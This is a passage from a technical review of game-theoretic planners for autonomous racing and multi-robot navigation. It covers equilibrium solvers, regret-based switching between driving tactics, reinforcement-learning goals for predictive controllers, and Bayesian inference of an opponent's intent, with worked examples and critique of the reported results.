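for every alternative $u$ and $v$. The ego agent minimises $J$ and the opponent maximises it, so the left-hand inequality is the ego agent's guarantee.

*Nonlinear receding-horizon differential game for drone racing along a three-dimensional path* (Sung, Hoshino and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner based on this idea for two simulated drones with 15 state variables each. Each drone's objective rewards its own progress and penalizes its opponent's. Another term rewards the chasing drone for moving out of line with the leader, and the leading drone for staying in line with the chaser. The roles switch automatically when one drone passes the other. The planner has no hard collision constraint.

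An update took 0.8 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for an ordinary predictive controller that assumed its opponent would move at a constant speed. The plan covered only 0.4 seconds, which helps explain the speed of the updates. The solver finds points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a saddle point, but a point can satisfy them without being a saddle point, and the guarantee applies only if it is one.

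Sung and colleagues ran every pairing of the two planners from 100 random starts. The game planner always made more progress than the ordinary controller when chasing a leader that used the game planner, and did so in 61 of the 100 cases when the leader used the ordinary controller. In defence, the game planner always held back the chaser better than the ordinary controller did when the chaser used the ordinary controller, but in only 73 cases when the chaser used the game planner. Sung and colleagues suggest that the planner can be too cautious when its opponent is not fully adversarial. Spica and colleagues saw a similar effect when their faster drone lost time avoiding blocks that never came.

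### Learning the opponent's reply

The methods so far require the ego agent to know the opponent's cost function. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, replace it with a neural network trained on past interactions. The network takes the opponent's starting state and the ego car's planned trajectory, and predicts the inputs the opponent will respond with. Because it predicts inputs, the resulting motion always obeys the vehicle dynamics. The solver searches for a plan that is optimal for the ego car against a fixed opponent trajectory, and requires that trajectory to match the network's prediction for the plan.

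Optimising each player's trajectory while holding the opponent's fixed gives a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the evader has learned that the pursuer replies with $x = y/2$. If it substitutes this into its cost before optimising, it gets $y = 16/7$, the solution for an evader that commits first. If it optimises with $x$ fixed and then requires $x = y/2$, it gets the Nash solution, $y = 8/3$. The first calculation is right only if the pursuer will see the evader's choice before making its own.

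Rabbani and colleagues compared the method with two solvers that knew both cars' cost functions, using 1,200 random starts with two cars close together on a curve. The times below are for successful runs, and the last column gives the share of those runs in which the planned trajectories came closer than the safety distance.

| Method | Runs solved | Median time | 95th percentile | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
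| Iterated best response | 88.4% | 0.24 s | 0.84 s | 8.4% |
| DG-SQP | 62.0% | 0.70 s | 7.34 s | 0.8% |
| Learned reply | 70.0% | 0.84 s | 2.20 s | 7.1% |

In cases that both methods solved, the learned reply did about as well as the other methods on the ego car's objective, despite having less information. It is still too slow for driving, because each plan covers only half a second and takes longer than that to compute. Nearly all its failures occurred when the solver could not find a plan that satisfied both the collision constraint and the network's prediction. Rabbani and colleagues recommend larger safety margins and a check for situations unlike the training data. Iterated best response was the fastest method, and success rate alone would favour it, but it broke the safety distance about ten times as often as DG-SQP.

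### Reducing the game to one optimisation

Some games have a single function whose minimum is an equilibrium. Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, define a potential game as one with a function $F$ that keeps pace with every agent's cost. If agent $i$ alone changes its trajectory, $F$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's cost $J^i$:

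$$\Delta F = \Delta J^i.$$

At a minimum of $F$, no agent can lower its own cost, because doing so would also lower $F$. An ordinary single-agent optimiser can therefore find an equilibrium by minimising $F$.

A one-step game from Rabbani and colleagues has this property. Two robots start at 0 and have targets at 1 and −1. Each robot's individual cost increases with its speed, and both incur the same penalty if the gap between them differs from 0.5. The potential is the sum of their individual costs plus one copy of the shared penalty. It is lowest at the Nash equilibrium, where the robots' velocities are 1/3 and −1/3. Minimising the total cost, as a cooperative team would, counts the penalty twice and gives velocities of 0.3 and −0.3.

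Earlier planners of this kind required agents to assign matching costs to each other. In *Strategic Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Domains*, Bhatt, Jia and Mehr (2023) relax this requirement so that each agent's cost needs to change only in proportion to the potential, a single function shared by all the agents. They show that, under mild assumptions, any interaction between two agents meets this condition. The pursuer and evader must violate those assumptions, because closing the gap helps one and hurts the other, so no single function can fall with both agents' costs, however those costs are scaled.

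Racing costs such as $-s_i + c\,s_j$ fit a potential game if the cars choose fixed sequences of inputs, but only because $c\,s_j$ stays the same when car $i$ alone changes its plan. The potential therefore contains no reward for blocking. A planner can restore the incentive to block by letting the cars choose rules that react to each other.

*α-RACER* (Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry, 2025) takes this approach. Each car's rule has five numerical settings, which determine how closely the car follows its target line, how fast it tries to go, and how far it moves aside to overtake or across to block. A predictive controller then steers the car along the adjusted line. The resulting game has no exact potential, so the method learns an approximate one, $\Phi$, from 4,000 simulated three-car races with random settings. One set of neural networks estimates each car's long-term reward. Another network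 learns $\Phi$ so that, when one car alters its settings, the change in $\Phi$ approximately matches the change in that car's estimated reward. During a race, the planner looks for the settings that maximise $\Phi$.

If the changes never differ by more than $\alpha$, and the planner gets within $\lambda$ of the maximum, no car can gain more than $\lambda + \alpha$ by changing its own settings. On the training data, the difference stayed within 10% of the range of rewards, with a median of about 2%. Kalaria and colleagues also found that the ego car could gain less than 3% of the range by changing its settings in the race states they plotted. Neither measurement bounds the error in situations the networks have not seen.

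Kalaria and colleagues tested the planner in sets of 99 simulated races against two opponents, so an average car would win 33. It won 73 against cars that used iterated best response with a two-second horizon, and 91 against cars trained by reinforcement learning in races against themselves. Kalaria and colleagues wrote both baselines themselves and acknowledge that more training or tuning might improve the reinforcement learning one. The planner won only 52 races against cars that used the same method but gave more weight to the distant future.

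In one race shown by Kalaria and colleagues, a car using iterated best response overtook the ego car on a straight but then braked hard for the next turn, where the ego car passed it again. Some of the ego car's advantage may therefore come from looking further ahead rather than from a better equilibrium.

### Searching for an equilibrium

A search can compare trajectories even when small adjustments can't turn one into another. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) first build a graph for each vehicle. Each node is a state (position, heading, speed and steering angle), and each edge is a one-second movement that the vehicle can physically make. An outer search extends the trajectories of all the vehicles together, starting with the most promising. For each candidate set of trajectories, an inner search takes each vehicle in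 turn, holds the others' trajectories fixed, and looks for a trajectory that better meets that vehicle's own objective. If it finds one, the outer search discards the candidate and every extension of it.

Discarding candidates is safe because any opening part of an equilibrium trajectory is itself an equilibrium. If a vehicle had a better way to reach the same intermediate state, it could take that and then continue as before, so the full trajectory would not be an equilibrium. Engle and colleagues use this property to prove that the search returns the best equilibrium on the graph, according to an overall objective chosen by the designer. But the inner search considers only alternatives that end in the same state after the same number of steps, so it would not detect that a car could gain by finishing somewhere else, such as further ahead, which matters a good deal in a race.

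The method found most two-car solutions in under five seconds. In one case, adding a third car on the racetrack increased the solution time from 0.25 seconds to almost nine minutes. Building the graph for an overtaking scenario took several hours, although the same vehicle can reuse it. The plan is also open-loop.

Sampling is faster but considers fewer strategies. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a swarm of trial solutions to search among 160 strategies for each of two agents, and reports finding an answer in under 50 milliseconds. The result is an equilibrium only among those strategies, so a manoeuvre outside the set can still beat it. Any method that looks for a single trajectory per car will also fail where the only equilibrium requires the planner to randomise between trajectories, as at the corner.

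### When the agents choose different equilibria

The two model cars of Liniger and Lygeros collide if each follows the equilibrium that favors it. Most fast solvers return an equilibrium near their starting guess without comparing it with others.

Imran and colleagues' planner considers the different combinations of sides on which agents can pass each other, of which there were 270 in one example with five agents. It ranks the combinations by path length, smoothness and crowding, starts the solver once from each of the best few, and keeps the solution with the lowest objective value. It also penalizes changing sides between updates, so that the robots do not keep switching. In 100 simulated scenarios with three robots, the robots finished about 9% sooner and kept further apart than with a single starting guess. The faster version of the planner took about 22 milliseconds per update for three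 agents but more than a second for six.

In a test with two real robots and an unpredictable pedestrian, the planner with one starting guess crashed when its solver failed, while the planner that compared passing sides found another way around. Trying several equilibria thus helped the robots recover when the pedestrian did not follow the expected one, though the test covered only one scenario at walking pace.

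Finding the best equilibrium does not ensure that the opponent will follow it. Engle and colleagues gave vehicles trajectories from different equilibria of the same game, and in most of the cases they tested, the vehicles collided. They then let each vehicle observe the others and replan at every step, choosing the equilibrium that was best for itself. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision because each vehicle kept planning as if the others would give way. Replanning worked only in simple cases, such as cars that started far apart on a track, where the vehicles' preferred equilibria were nearly the same.

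For road traffic, Engle and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could set the objective that selects the equilibrium, for example through right-of-way rules. For competitive settings, they propose a mediator that privately recommends an action to each agent. A race car usually has no mediator, so it must infer from its opponent's movements which equilibrium the opponent is following.

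## Choosing tactics from a short list while a planner steers

A car can play the game over a short list of driving styles and leave the steering to an ordinary motion planner, which avoids searching for an equilibrium between trajectories. *Game-theoretic Objective Space Planning* (Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner of this kind, first described in 2022. *Bridging the Gap* (Zheng and colleagues, revised 2025) presents the same planner with new terms and more detail on how it finds the driving styles.

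The motion planner is the lower layer. At each update, it picks target points in a grid around the racing line, computes a drivable path to each one, and combines each path with several speed profiles. It then scores every trajectory on seven penalties. Four depend on the path's sharpest bend, its length, its distance from the racing line, and how far it departs from the previous plan. The other three are for collision with the opponent, low speed, and high speed in sharp bends. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest weighted total.

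A policy therefore consists of seven cost weights and a factor that scales the car's speed. In one example, a car with a low weight on leaving the racing line pulls out and keeps its speed as it passes the opponent, while a car with a high weight slows down and follows. A trajectory that hits the edge of the track has an infinite cost, but a collision with the opponent has a finite one, so some policies will risk contact.

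### Two axes of driving style

A game over eight continuous weights would still be too large to solve, so Zheng and colleagues describe each policy by two scores, aggressiveness and restraint. They call the resulting plane the Objective Space, and in *Bridging the Gap* the Policy Characteristic Space. The scores over a stretch of driving are

$$f_{\text{agg}} = s_{\text{ego}} - s_{\text{opp}}, \qquad f_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,\min_q \frac{r_{t,q}}{c_{t,q}}.$$

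Aggressiveness is how much further the ego car gets than its opponent. Restraint is computed from the car's laser scanner. At time $t$, beam $q$ measures a distance $r_{t,q}$ to the nearest object, and the car is closing that distance at speed $c_{t,q}$, so the time to collision along that beam is $r_{t,q}/c_{t,q}$. Restraint is the shortest such time at each step, ignoring beams where the distance is not shrinking, averaged over the $T$ time steps. Both papers put a minus sign in front of the average, which would make the riskiest car the most restrained. This is presumably a slip, since it contradicts their description of the axis.

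The first paper calculates closing speed from the car's own speed along each beam, so its formula treats the opponent as stationary. A car that closely follows another at the same speed therefore scores as unrestrained, even though the gap is not shrinking.

### Building the collection of policies

The planner needs policies that offer good trade-offs between the two scores. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. For example, a policy scoring 0.7 and 0.6 dominates one scoring 0.5 and 0.5, but a policy scoring 0.7 and 0.4 does not. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, the curve of best available trade-offs.

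Zheng and colleagues look for this curve with an evolutionary algorithm, a process they call population synthesis. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws 100 sets of weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. It tests each set in 120 simulated encounters lasting 8 seconds, with random opponents on random sections of track, and averages the two scores.
3. It ranks the sets by how much they enlarge the area under the curve of best trade-offs, and adds the top ones to an archive.
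4. It shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the successful sets.

One round takes 12,000 short simulations, all run before the race. To encourage exploration, the algorithm also adds 10% to a policy's aggressiveness score when the policy overtakes or crashes into the opponent, so the label "aggressive" partly reflects a tendency to crash.

The first paper keeps every policy within a small distance of the curve, then draws sets of 20 with a sampling method that favours policies that are far apart, so the car has a varied list.

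The policies may still be weak against a strong opponent, since the algorithm tests them only against random ones. Zheng and colleagues tried adding policies from the curve to the opponents during the search, but the search then settled too early on less competitive policies. A related method, Policy-Space Response Oracles, repeatedly trains a new policy to beat the current mixture of opponents. Its collection of policies gets harder to beat as it grows, but the policies can't be read as positions on a pair of axes.

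### A tactic as a step along one axis

With two axes, the car has four tactics. It can become more aggressive, less aggressive, more restrained, or less restrained. When it chooses one, the planner moves a fixed distance from the current policy's position along the corresponding axis and loads the weights of the policy nearest to the new point. The motion planner then continues with the new weights, so the steering stays continuous.

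A tactic cannot always change one score without changing the other. Suppose four policies on the curve have aggressiveness and restraint scores of (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and each step has length 1.5. From (1, 3), becoming more aggressive means aiming for (2.5, 3), and becoming less restrained means aiming for (1, 1.5). The nearest policy to both points is (2, 2). Similarly, becoming less aggressive and becoming more restrained both lead to (0, 4). So the four tactics produce only two different moves, one in each direction along the curve. Keeping policies slightly off the curve can let the tactics differ, but probably only a little.

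The car chooses a tactic every 8 seconds. In tests without an opponent, it took about 49 seconds to drive two laps, so it can change tactics about three times a lap. That is too slow for choosing between the inside and the outside as a corner approaches. The motion planner makes that choice using the current weights, without game theory.

### Scoring a tactic by its regret

The upper layer chooses between tactics using an adapted form of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games in which players make several decisions without knowing everything about each other. The regret for an action is how much better an agent would have done by taking that action than by following its current strategy. The agent plays the game many times against a copy of itself, adds up the regret for each action, and shifts its strategy towards actions with positive totals.

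In the corner from the first example, an attack succeeds 80% of the time on an open inside, 40% on an open outside and never on a covered side. In the first round, both cars choose a side with equal probability. Attacking the inside would then succeed 40% of the time and attacking the outside 20%, while the chasing car's even mixture succeeds 30%. Its regrets are therefore 0.1 for the inside and −0.1 for the outside.

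A rule called regret matching ignores negative totals and chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive total, so the chasing car attacks the inside in the second round. The leading car, using the same rule, covers the inside. The attack fails, whereas an attack on the outside would have succeeded 40% of the time. The chasing car's totals are now 0.1 for the inside and 0.3 for the outside, so in the third round it attacks the inside with probability 0.25 and the outside with 0.75. Over many rounds, its average strategy approaches the equilibrium, in which it attacks the inside one-third of the time.

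A race has a sequence of decisions, so the method needs a separate regret for each situation in which a car has to choose. The value of situation $I$ to car $i$ is

$$v_i(I) = \sum_{z} p_{-i}(I)\; p(I \to z)\; u_i(z),$$

where the sum runs over every possible end of the race $z$ that can follow from $I$, and $u_i(z)$ is the car's payoff there. The factor $p(I \to z)$ is the probability of reaching that end from $I$ if both cars follow their strategies. The factor $p_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that the opponent's choices lead to $I$, leaving out the car's own. The value is counterfactual because it assumes that the car itself has done whatever was needed to get there. After $K$ rounds, the regret for tactic $a$ is

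$$R^K(I,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(v_i^k(I,a) - v_i^k(I)\bigr),$$

where $v_i^k(I,a)$ is the value if the car takes tactic $a$ at $I$ and then continues with its strategy from round $k$.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy's distance from equilibrium after $K$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the error takes at most about four times as many rounds. The race's payoff is zero-sum, but a crash scores zero, which gives a losing car a reason to crash.

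Zheng and colleagues prefer regret to ordinary reinforcement learning partly because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and most of the reward in a race comes at the finish. This argument is weak for a race of fixed length, since a designer can leave out the discount. Their stronger reason for using a game method is that it accounts for how the opponent might switch.

### Predicting the regret with a network

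The standard method stores a regret for every situation, but the cars' scores vary continuously, so a race has infinitely many situations. Zheng and colleagues therefore train a neural network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units to predict the regret. Its input is 40 numbers that encode both cars' positions on the two axes so far, the tactics taken and the tactic under consideration.

To produce the training data, they simulate every combination of tactics that two cars could choose. Three switches among four tactics give $4^3 = 64$ sequences for each car, and pairing every sequence with every other gives $64^2 = 4{,}096$ games. Each car can start with any of 20 policies, which makes 400 starting pairs and

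$$400 \times 4{,}096 = 1{,}638{,}400$$

games in total. They calculate the regrets from the results, and the network learns to predict them in one step, without repeating the rounds during a race.

The count doesn't quite match the races that follow, in which each car makes four switches. Four switches would give 256 sequences per car and about 26 million games, which matches the formula in *Bridging the Gap*. The network may therefore have learned from games one decision shorter than its races.

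The cars cannot switch much more often, because each extra decision multiplies the number of games by 16. Replanning over a shorter horizon could reduce the number, but the payoff would then have to include an estimate of who will eventually win. Adding tactics would not necessarily improve the strategy. Game theorists have found cases where a finer version of a game produces a strategy that is easier to exploit in the full game than the strategy from a coarser version.

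During a race, the car drives the first 8 seconds with a randomly chosen policy while it observes its opponent. It then calculates the opponent's two scores, uses the network to predict the regret of each tactic, and chooses the tactic with the highest predicted regret. It repeats this every 8 seconds until the race ends.

### Results in simulated races

Although the abstracts of both papers mention scaled vehicles, every reported race took place in a simulator built for small-scale race cars. The physics is fairly detailed, since the simulated cars can slide sideways, but the results do not show that the planner works with the delays and sensor noise of a real car.

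Zheng and colleagues compared a car that switches policies with one that keeps its starting policy, racing each against three kinds of opponent. None of the opponents changed policy during a race. The first used a policy from the same collection. The second used weights drawn at random from everything the search had tried, good or bad. The third was an outside planner that had won an annual competition for autonomous race cars. Each comparison covered 4,000 races of 40 seconds, with the cars starting side by side and swapping sides. The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if switching had no effect.

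| Track | Opponent | Win rate without switching | Win rate with switching | Gain in points | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Fixed policy | 51.5% | 56.9% | 5.4 | 0.014 |
| Seen in training | Random weights | 62.4% | 67.0% | 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Seen in training | Outside planner | 58.6% | 59.7% | 1.1 | 0.086 |
| New | Fixed policy | 55.3% | 62.8% | 7.5 | 0.012 |
| New | Random weights | 62.5% | 73.8% | 11.3 | 0.003 |
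| New | Outside planner | 55.6% | 56.5% | 0.9 | 0.147 |

Switching helped against opponents that used the same motion planner. Against the outside planner, the gains were about one point and not statistically significant. The fixed policies already beat that planner in 58.6% and 55.6% of races, so nearly all the advantage over it came from choosing the weights before the race. This is a good result for the evolutionary search, but it gives little support to the claim that switching carries over to unfamiliar opponents.

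The new track was also only partly unfamiliar. The network and the policies had not seen it before, but the motion planner received an optimised racing line for it.

Two cars with fixed policies from the same collection should each win about half the time. In these races, the ego car won 51.5% on the familiar track and 55.3% on the new one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of policies and starting positions may have biased the results. Comparing switching with not switching should cancel part of this bias, because both types of ego car faced the same kinds of opponent, but the absolute win rates are less reliable.

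The first paper also reports a much larger advantage from an uneven comparison. A car had to complete two laps alone, and the collection's policies succeeded in all 20 trials on each track. A neural network trained to steer left, right or straight on succeeded in 30% of trials on the familiar track and 25% on the new one. A network with continuous steering and throttle never succeeded. The networks had only laser readings, whereas the motion planner had the racing line, and the network that could finish drove at a constant 5 metres per second. The experiment, which *Bridging the Gap* omits, mainly shows the value of a good motion planner.

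### What the switching contributes

The opponents never switched tactics, so the races did not test whether the planner can compete with an opponent that also adapts. Against a fixed opponent, the best approach is to work out how it drives and settle on the policy that beats it. An adaptive opponent could, for example, drive cautiously for the first 8 seconds, wait for the ego car to become aggressive, and then change style.

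The gains may come from being able to switch policies at all, rather than from regret minimisation. The switching car started with a randomly chosen policy and could abandon it, while the car it was compared with had to keep a bad one for the whole race. Against random opponents on the new track, switching also narrowed the spread of win rates from 27.8 points to 17.2, as one would expect if it mostly helped cars that started with a poor policy. Zheng and colleagues did not race a car that switched by a simple rule, such as becoming more aggressive whenever it falls behind, and such a car might have gained just as much.

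Always taking the tactic with the highest regret also loses the guarantee that an equilibrium provides. In the third round at the corner, the outside has the highest total, so this rule would attack the outside every time. A leading car that knew the rule would cover the outside and never be passed. The equilibrium mixture succeeds about 27% of the time whatever the leading car does.

Switching to regret matching at the last moment would not fully restore the guarantee, because it applies to the average strategy over all rounds. Regret matching on the final totals gives only the next round's strategy, which can be far from that average. A planner that needs the guarantee should train its network to predict the average strategy and then choose tactics at random with those probabilities.

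Zheng and colleagues say they choose the tactic with the highest regret because this performs better in practice. That is plausible against opponents that never adapt, since randomising would sometimes pick a worse tactic for no benefit. Choosing this way also makes each decision easier to explain. It would be a disadvantage only against an opponent that had learned to predict the car.

### How much the labels explain

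*Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2022), which presents the same planner, argues that people cannot understand a game-theoretic decision made directly over a car's motion. It compares a step along one of the two axes to moving to a neighbouring square on a grid. An engineer reading the log would see that the car became more aggressive after 16 seconds, which is easier to follow than a change in eight weights.

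The evidence that this helps comes from a few selected races. In one, the two cars are level until the ego car classes its opponent as cautious and becomes more aggressive. It then slows down less through a chicane and passes. The ego car also wins four other races, becoming aggressive at once against cautious opponents and waiting for an opportunity against aggressive ones. These examples make sense, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the pattern holds or what happens in races the car loses. They also did not test whether people could use the labels to predict what the car would do.

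The labels describe results, which can have several causes. Aggressiveness is the lead a car gains, so the two cars' scores over the same stretch always add up to zero. A slow car, or one stuck behind a good block, looks cautious even if its driver is trying hard to pass, and a much faster car looks aggressive even if it takes no risks. The log shows which tactic the car chose, but the reason for the choice is hard to interpret because it is a number from a network with 2,048 hidden units.

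### Learning goals for a predictive controller

The upper layer can instead give the controller targets to follow. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Strategic Motion Planning in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues train a network that sets a target speed and a target position across the track. A predictive controller then plans 5 seconds ahead, staying as close to these targets as the track edges, grip and surrounding cars allow. If the targets require an impossible move, the controller plans the nearest possible one it can find.

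The network learned by reinforcement learning in one-minute simulated races against three opponents. The reward at each step was 1 for every opponent behind the car, plus the car's speed along the track divided by 200. At the top speed of 60 metres per second, the speed term is 0.3, less than a third of the reward for being ahead of one more opponent. The car learned to overtake slower opponents and block faster ones, and did better overall than the same controller with fixed targets. Computing a new plan took about 7 milliseconds on average.

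Reiter and colleagues also trained a single network to control the car directly. It could not reliably avoid crashes and had trouble staying within the limit on sideways acceleration. When it started ahead of faster cars, it learned to drive slowly and concentrate on blocking, and it never learned to overtake efficiently. The two-layer car started with a controller that could already drive well, so its training could focus on tactics.

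This planner doesn't solve a game, because its opponents follow fixed rules throughout training and testing. The network learns the best reply to those rules and may do badly against a driver with different habits. The planner's safety guarantee depends on the vehicle model and the predictions of the other cars being right. The controller also enforces the minimum distance from other cars through a very heavy penalty, so it can break that limit if it finds no other solution.

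In the blocking study, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, the network has a more specific role. It places several reference points on the track ahead, and the predictive controller pulls its trajectory towards them. The study tested this in simulation, on a real circuit's layout, against a chasing car with more grip. On average, the leading car stayed ahead for 14.6 seconds with the reference points and 8.8 seconds without them.

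The car held its opponent back mainly by slowing down before a corner while covering the inside, which forced the chasing car to brake and lose the benefit of its extra grip. The network sometimes placed reference points side by side across the track, which no car could follow in sequence. The controller responded by slowing down and moving sideways, which happened to block well. The tactic therefore came partly from the controller and could not have been identified from the reference points alone.

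The results varied widely between sections of the track. In one section, the leading car stayed ahead for the full 20-second simulation with the reference points, compared with 7.6 seconds without them. In another, the opponent passed after 6.3 seconds with the reference points and 8.8 seconds without them. The averages also cover only the five sections where the plain controller had failed. It had kept the opponent behind in the other four by driving its normal line, and the study does not report whether the reference points would have helped or hurt there. The comparison shows that the network can help this controller, but the study did not compare the combination with a planner designed to block.

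A car that brakes and moves across to hold up a rival may also break racing rules. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) presents another two-layer planner, which builds two rules of sportsmanship into the game. One limits how often a defending driver may change line, and the other requires cars to leave each other enough space. The planner's upper layer searches a tree of discrete moves. According to the blocking study, this kind of search handles high-level tactics well but limits how quickly a car can respond at speed.

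### Tactics written as logical rules

Designers can also write the tactics as rules. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, eventually or next be true. For example, a rule could say that whenever a car leaves the right-hand lane, it must eventually return.

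Before the car or robot sets off, a program turns the rules into a game between the vehicle or robot and everyone else. Solving the game produces a template that shows which actions in each situation are forbidden, which are allowed only a limited number of times, and which must happen again and again if the situation keeps recurring. Any strategy that respects the template satisfies the rules, so the car or robot can wait to see what the others are doing before it makes its final choice.

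The lower layer turns this template into motion by converting the actions that must recur into target positions and the forbidden actions into regions to avoid. The planner then prepares a continuation for each intent the other agents might have. In simulated merges with three cars, the solver averaged 3 to 39 milliseconds, depending on the length of the plan.

Schweppe and Schmuck ran the system on a small wheeled robot, which had to enter a region that it could not share with another robot. A version that ignored the other robot's likely movements drove straight in and broke the rule when the other robot arrived. The full system anticipated the arrival and took a different route, then started back as the other robot was leaving. In a motorway simulation, a simpler controller that looked only a short way ahead pulled out in front of a faster car and forced it to brake. The full system stayed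 in its lane until the car had passed.

The logical guarantee covers only the car's own rules, and it holds only while the other agents behave as the designer assumed. In the motorway test, the other cars obeyed the traffic rules. A racing opponent may gain an advantage by violating the designer's assumptions, and the guarantee then no longer holds. The lower layer weakens the guarantee further because it enforces some forbidden regions only when confidence that they apply is high enough, and because its solver replaces hard limits with penalties.

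### Learning by self-play

In self-play, a program learns by competing against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Werner, Seyde and colleagues, in *Dynamic Multi-Team Racing* (2023), used self-play to train both layers of a planner for races between teams of two cars. Every two seconds, the upper network sets a goal further along the track and how precisely the car must reach it. The lower network chooses steering and speed 20 times a second, and can depart from the goal for something more urgent, such as a car in the way.

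The lower network trained alone first, because the upper network could not learn which goals were useful until the car could reach them. The two then took turns training. Their opponents included both earlier versions of themselves and simple cars that followed a path, so that the networks did not learn to beat only their own style of driving. Training ran 2,048 simulations at once and took about 8 hours on one graphics card.

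Werner and colleagues then ran the networks on real one-tenth-scale cars without further training. Their team ran 20 five-lap races against each of two opposing teams, one using a predictive controller and the other using similar networks trained without a shared team reward. It won more than 70% of its races against each. When it started in first place, it won 92% of its races against the predictive controller and every race against the other networks.

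The cars learned tactics that nobody had listed in advance. One held back to block both opponents while its teammate drove away. They also learned to push opponents aside from behind. The training penalized collisions, but neither network had a hard constraint to prevent them. Teammates sometimes jostled each other and cut corners.

A single network can also learn by self-play. Werner and colleagues cite an earlier system, *Deep Latent Competition*, which learned to race one opponent in simulation by building an internal model of the opponent's behavior. They also cite a network that beat human champions in the video game Gran Turismo after training with reinforcement learning and hand-designed practice scenarios. The crashes of Reiter and colleagues' single network therefore don't rule out the approach, but they suggest that such a network needs more training and more carefully designed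 rewards than one that starts with a competent controller.

### When each design suits

No experiment has raced all these planners on the same track, so a designer cannot choose between them by win rate. The choice depends on how quickly tactics must change, what the designer knows about the opponent, and how strictly the car must obey limits.

Zheng and colleagues' list of tactics suits a long contest in which opponents keep a recognisable style and engineers want a readable record of the car's decisions. It would suit team strategy over a race better than a fight for one corner. The network needs millions of simulated games, which have to be run again whenever the list changes.

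A network that sets goals for a predictive controller is the better choice when tactics depend on exact position, as in blocking, or when the car is close to the limit of its grip. The designer can improve the controller without deciding in advance what the tactics should be. But the training opponents need to resemble the real ones, and it is harder to tell the car's purpose from a target position than from a named tactic.

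Logical rules suit warehouses and roads, where other agents mostly follow known conventions and avoiding forbidden actions matters more than saving time. In racing against an opponent, these rules are more useful for setting limits than for choosing an attack.

Self-play suits contests in which the designer cannot list the useful tactics or describe the opponent, but can simulate the vehicles accurately with little computation. If both layers are networks, the car needs a separate safeguard against collisions. Replacing the lower network with a predictive controller would provide that safeguard, and the upper network could still learn from opponents that adapt.

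## Inferring an opponent's intent from its movements

Even a planner trained against many opponents must infer its current opponent's intent, usually from a few seconds of motion. Researchers use "intent" to mean a destination, a set of cost weights or a driving style, and inferring each requires different data.

An opponent's destination may be a point on a map, an exit from an intersection, or a target lane and speed. To infer it, the ego agent needs the opponent's recent positions and a set of possible destinations. The positions help only once the routes to those destinations begin to separate.

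Cost weights describe how the opponent trades one aim against another, such as progress against the risk of contact. To infer these weights, the ego agent must know which aims belong in the cost function and observe the opponent when those aims conflict. Observing a car alone on a straight doesn't show how much risk it would accept to stay in front.

A style, such as aggressive or cautious, sums up many choices in one or two numbers. Zheng and colleagues calculate theirs from 8 seconds of driving, regardless of why the driver drove that way. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) instead defines an aggressive car as one with a low weight on keeping a safe distance, which makes style a special case of cost weights. A car can infer another car's weight only when the two are close enough for that weight to affect how the other car drives.

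### Updating a belief after each observation

Suppose the chasing car must infer whether the leading car is about to defend the inside of the corner. By a certain point on the approach, a defender would have moved 0.6 metres towards the inside, while a car holding its line would not have moved. The observed position varies around these values with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres because of sensor noise and unsteady driving.

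The chasing car sees a move of 0.4 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the relative likelihoods of this observation for a defender and for a car holding its line are

$$e^{-(0.4-0.6)^2/(2\times 0.3^2)} = 0.80, \qquad e^{-(0.4-0)^2/(2\times 0.3^2)} = 0.41.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the chasing car started with no preference, its new probability that the leading car is defending is

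$$\frac{0.5\times 0.80}{0.5\times 0.80 + 0.5\times 0.41} = 0.66.$$

Each further observation of 0.4 metres multiplies the odds by 1.95 again, so three independent ones raise the probability to 0.88.

The estimated probability that the leading car will defend depends on the prior. If that car had defended against only one in five earlier attacks, the chasing car should start at 0.2. One observation would then raise the probability to 0.33, and three to 0.65.

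The planner must also account for whether its observations are independent. If the car has run wide over a bump, three camera images taken a twentieth of a second apart will all show the same error. In the extreme case, the three images contain no more information than one, and the probability should stay at 0.66. A planner that treats every image as independent evidence can become unjustifiably confident, reaching near certainty within half a second.

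### Solving the game backwards

The example took the defender's 0.6 metres as given, but how far a defender moves depends on what the chasing car does. The prediction therefore has to come from a game. An inverse game is the problem of finding the objectives that would make the observed movements an equilibrium. A typical solver works in a loop:

1. Guess the opponent's destination or cost weights.
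2. Solve the game with that guess to get equilibrium trajectories for both agents.
3. Compare the opponent's predicted trajectory with its observed one.
4. Calculate how the prediction would change if each guessed number changed slightly.
5. Adjust the guess to reduce the error, and repeat until it settles or time runs out.

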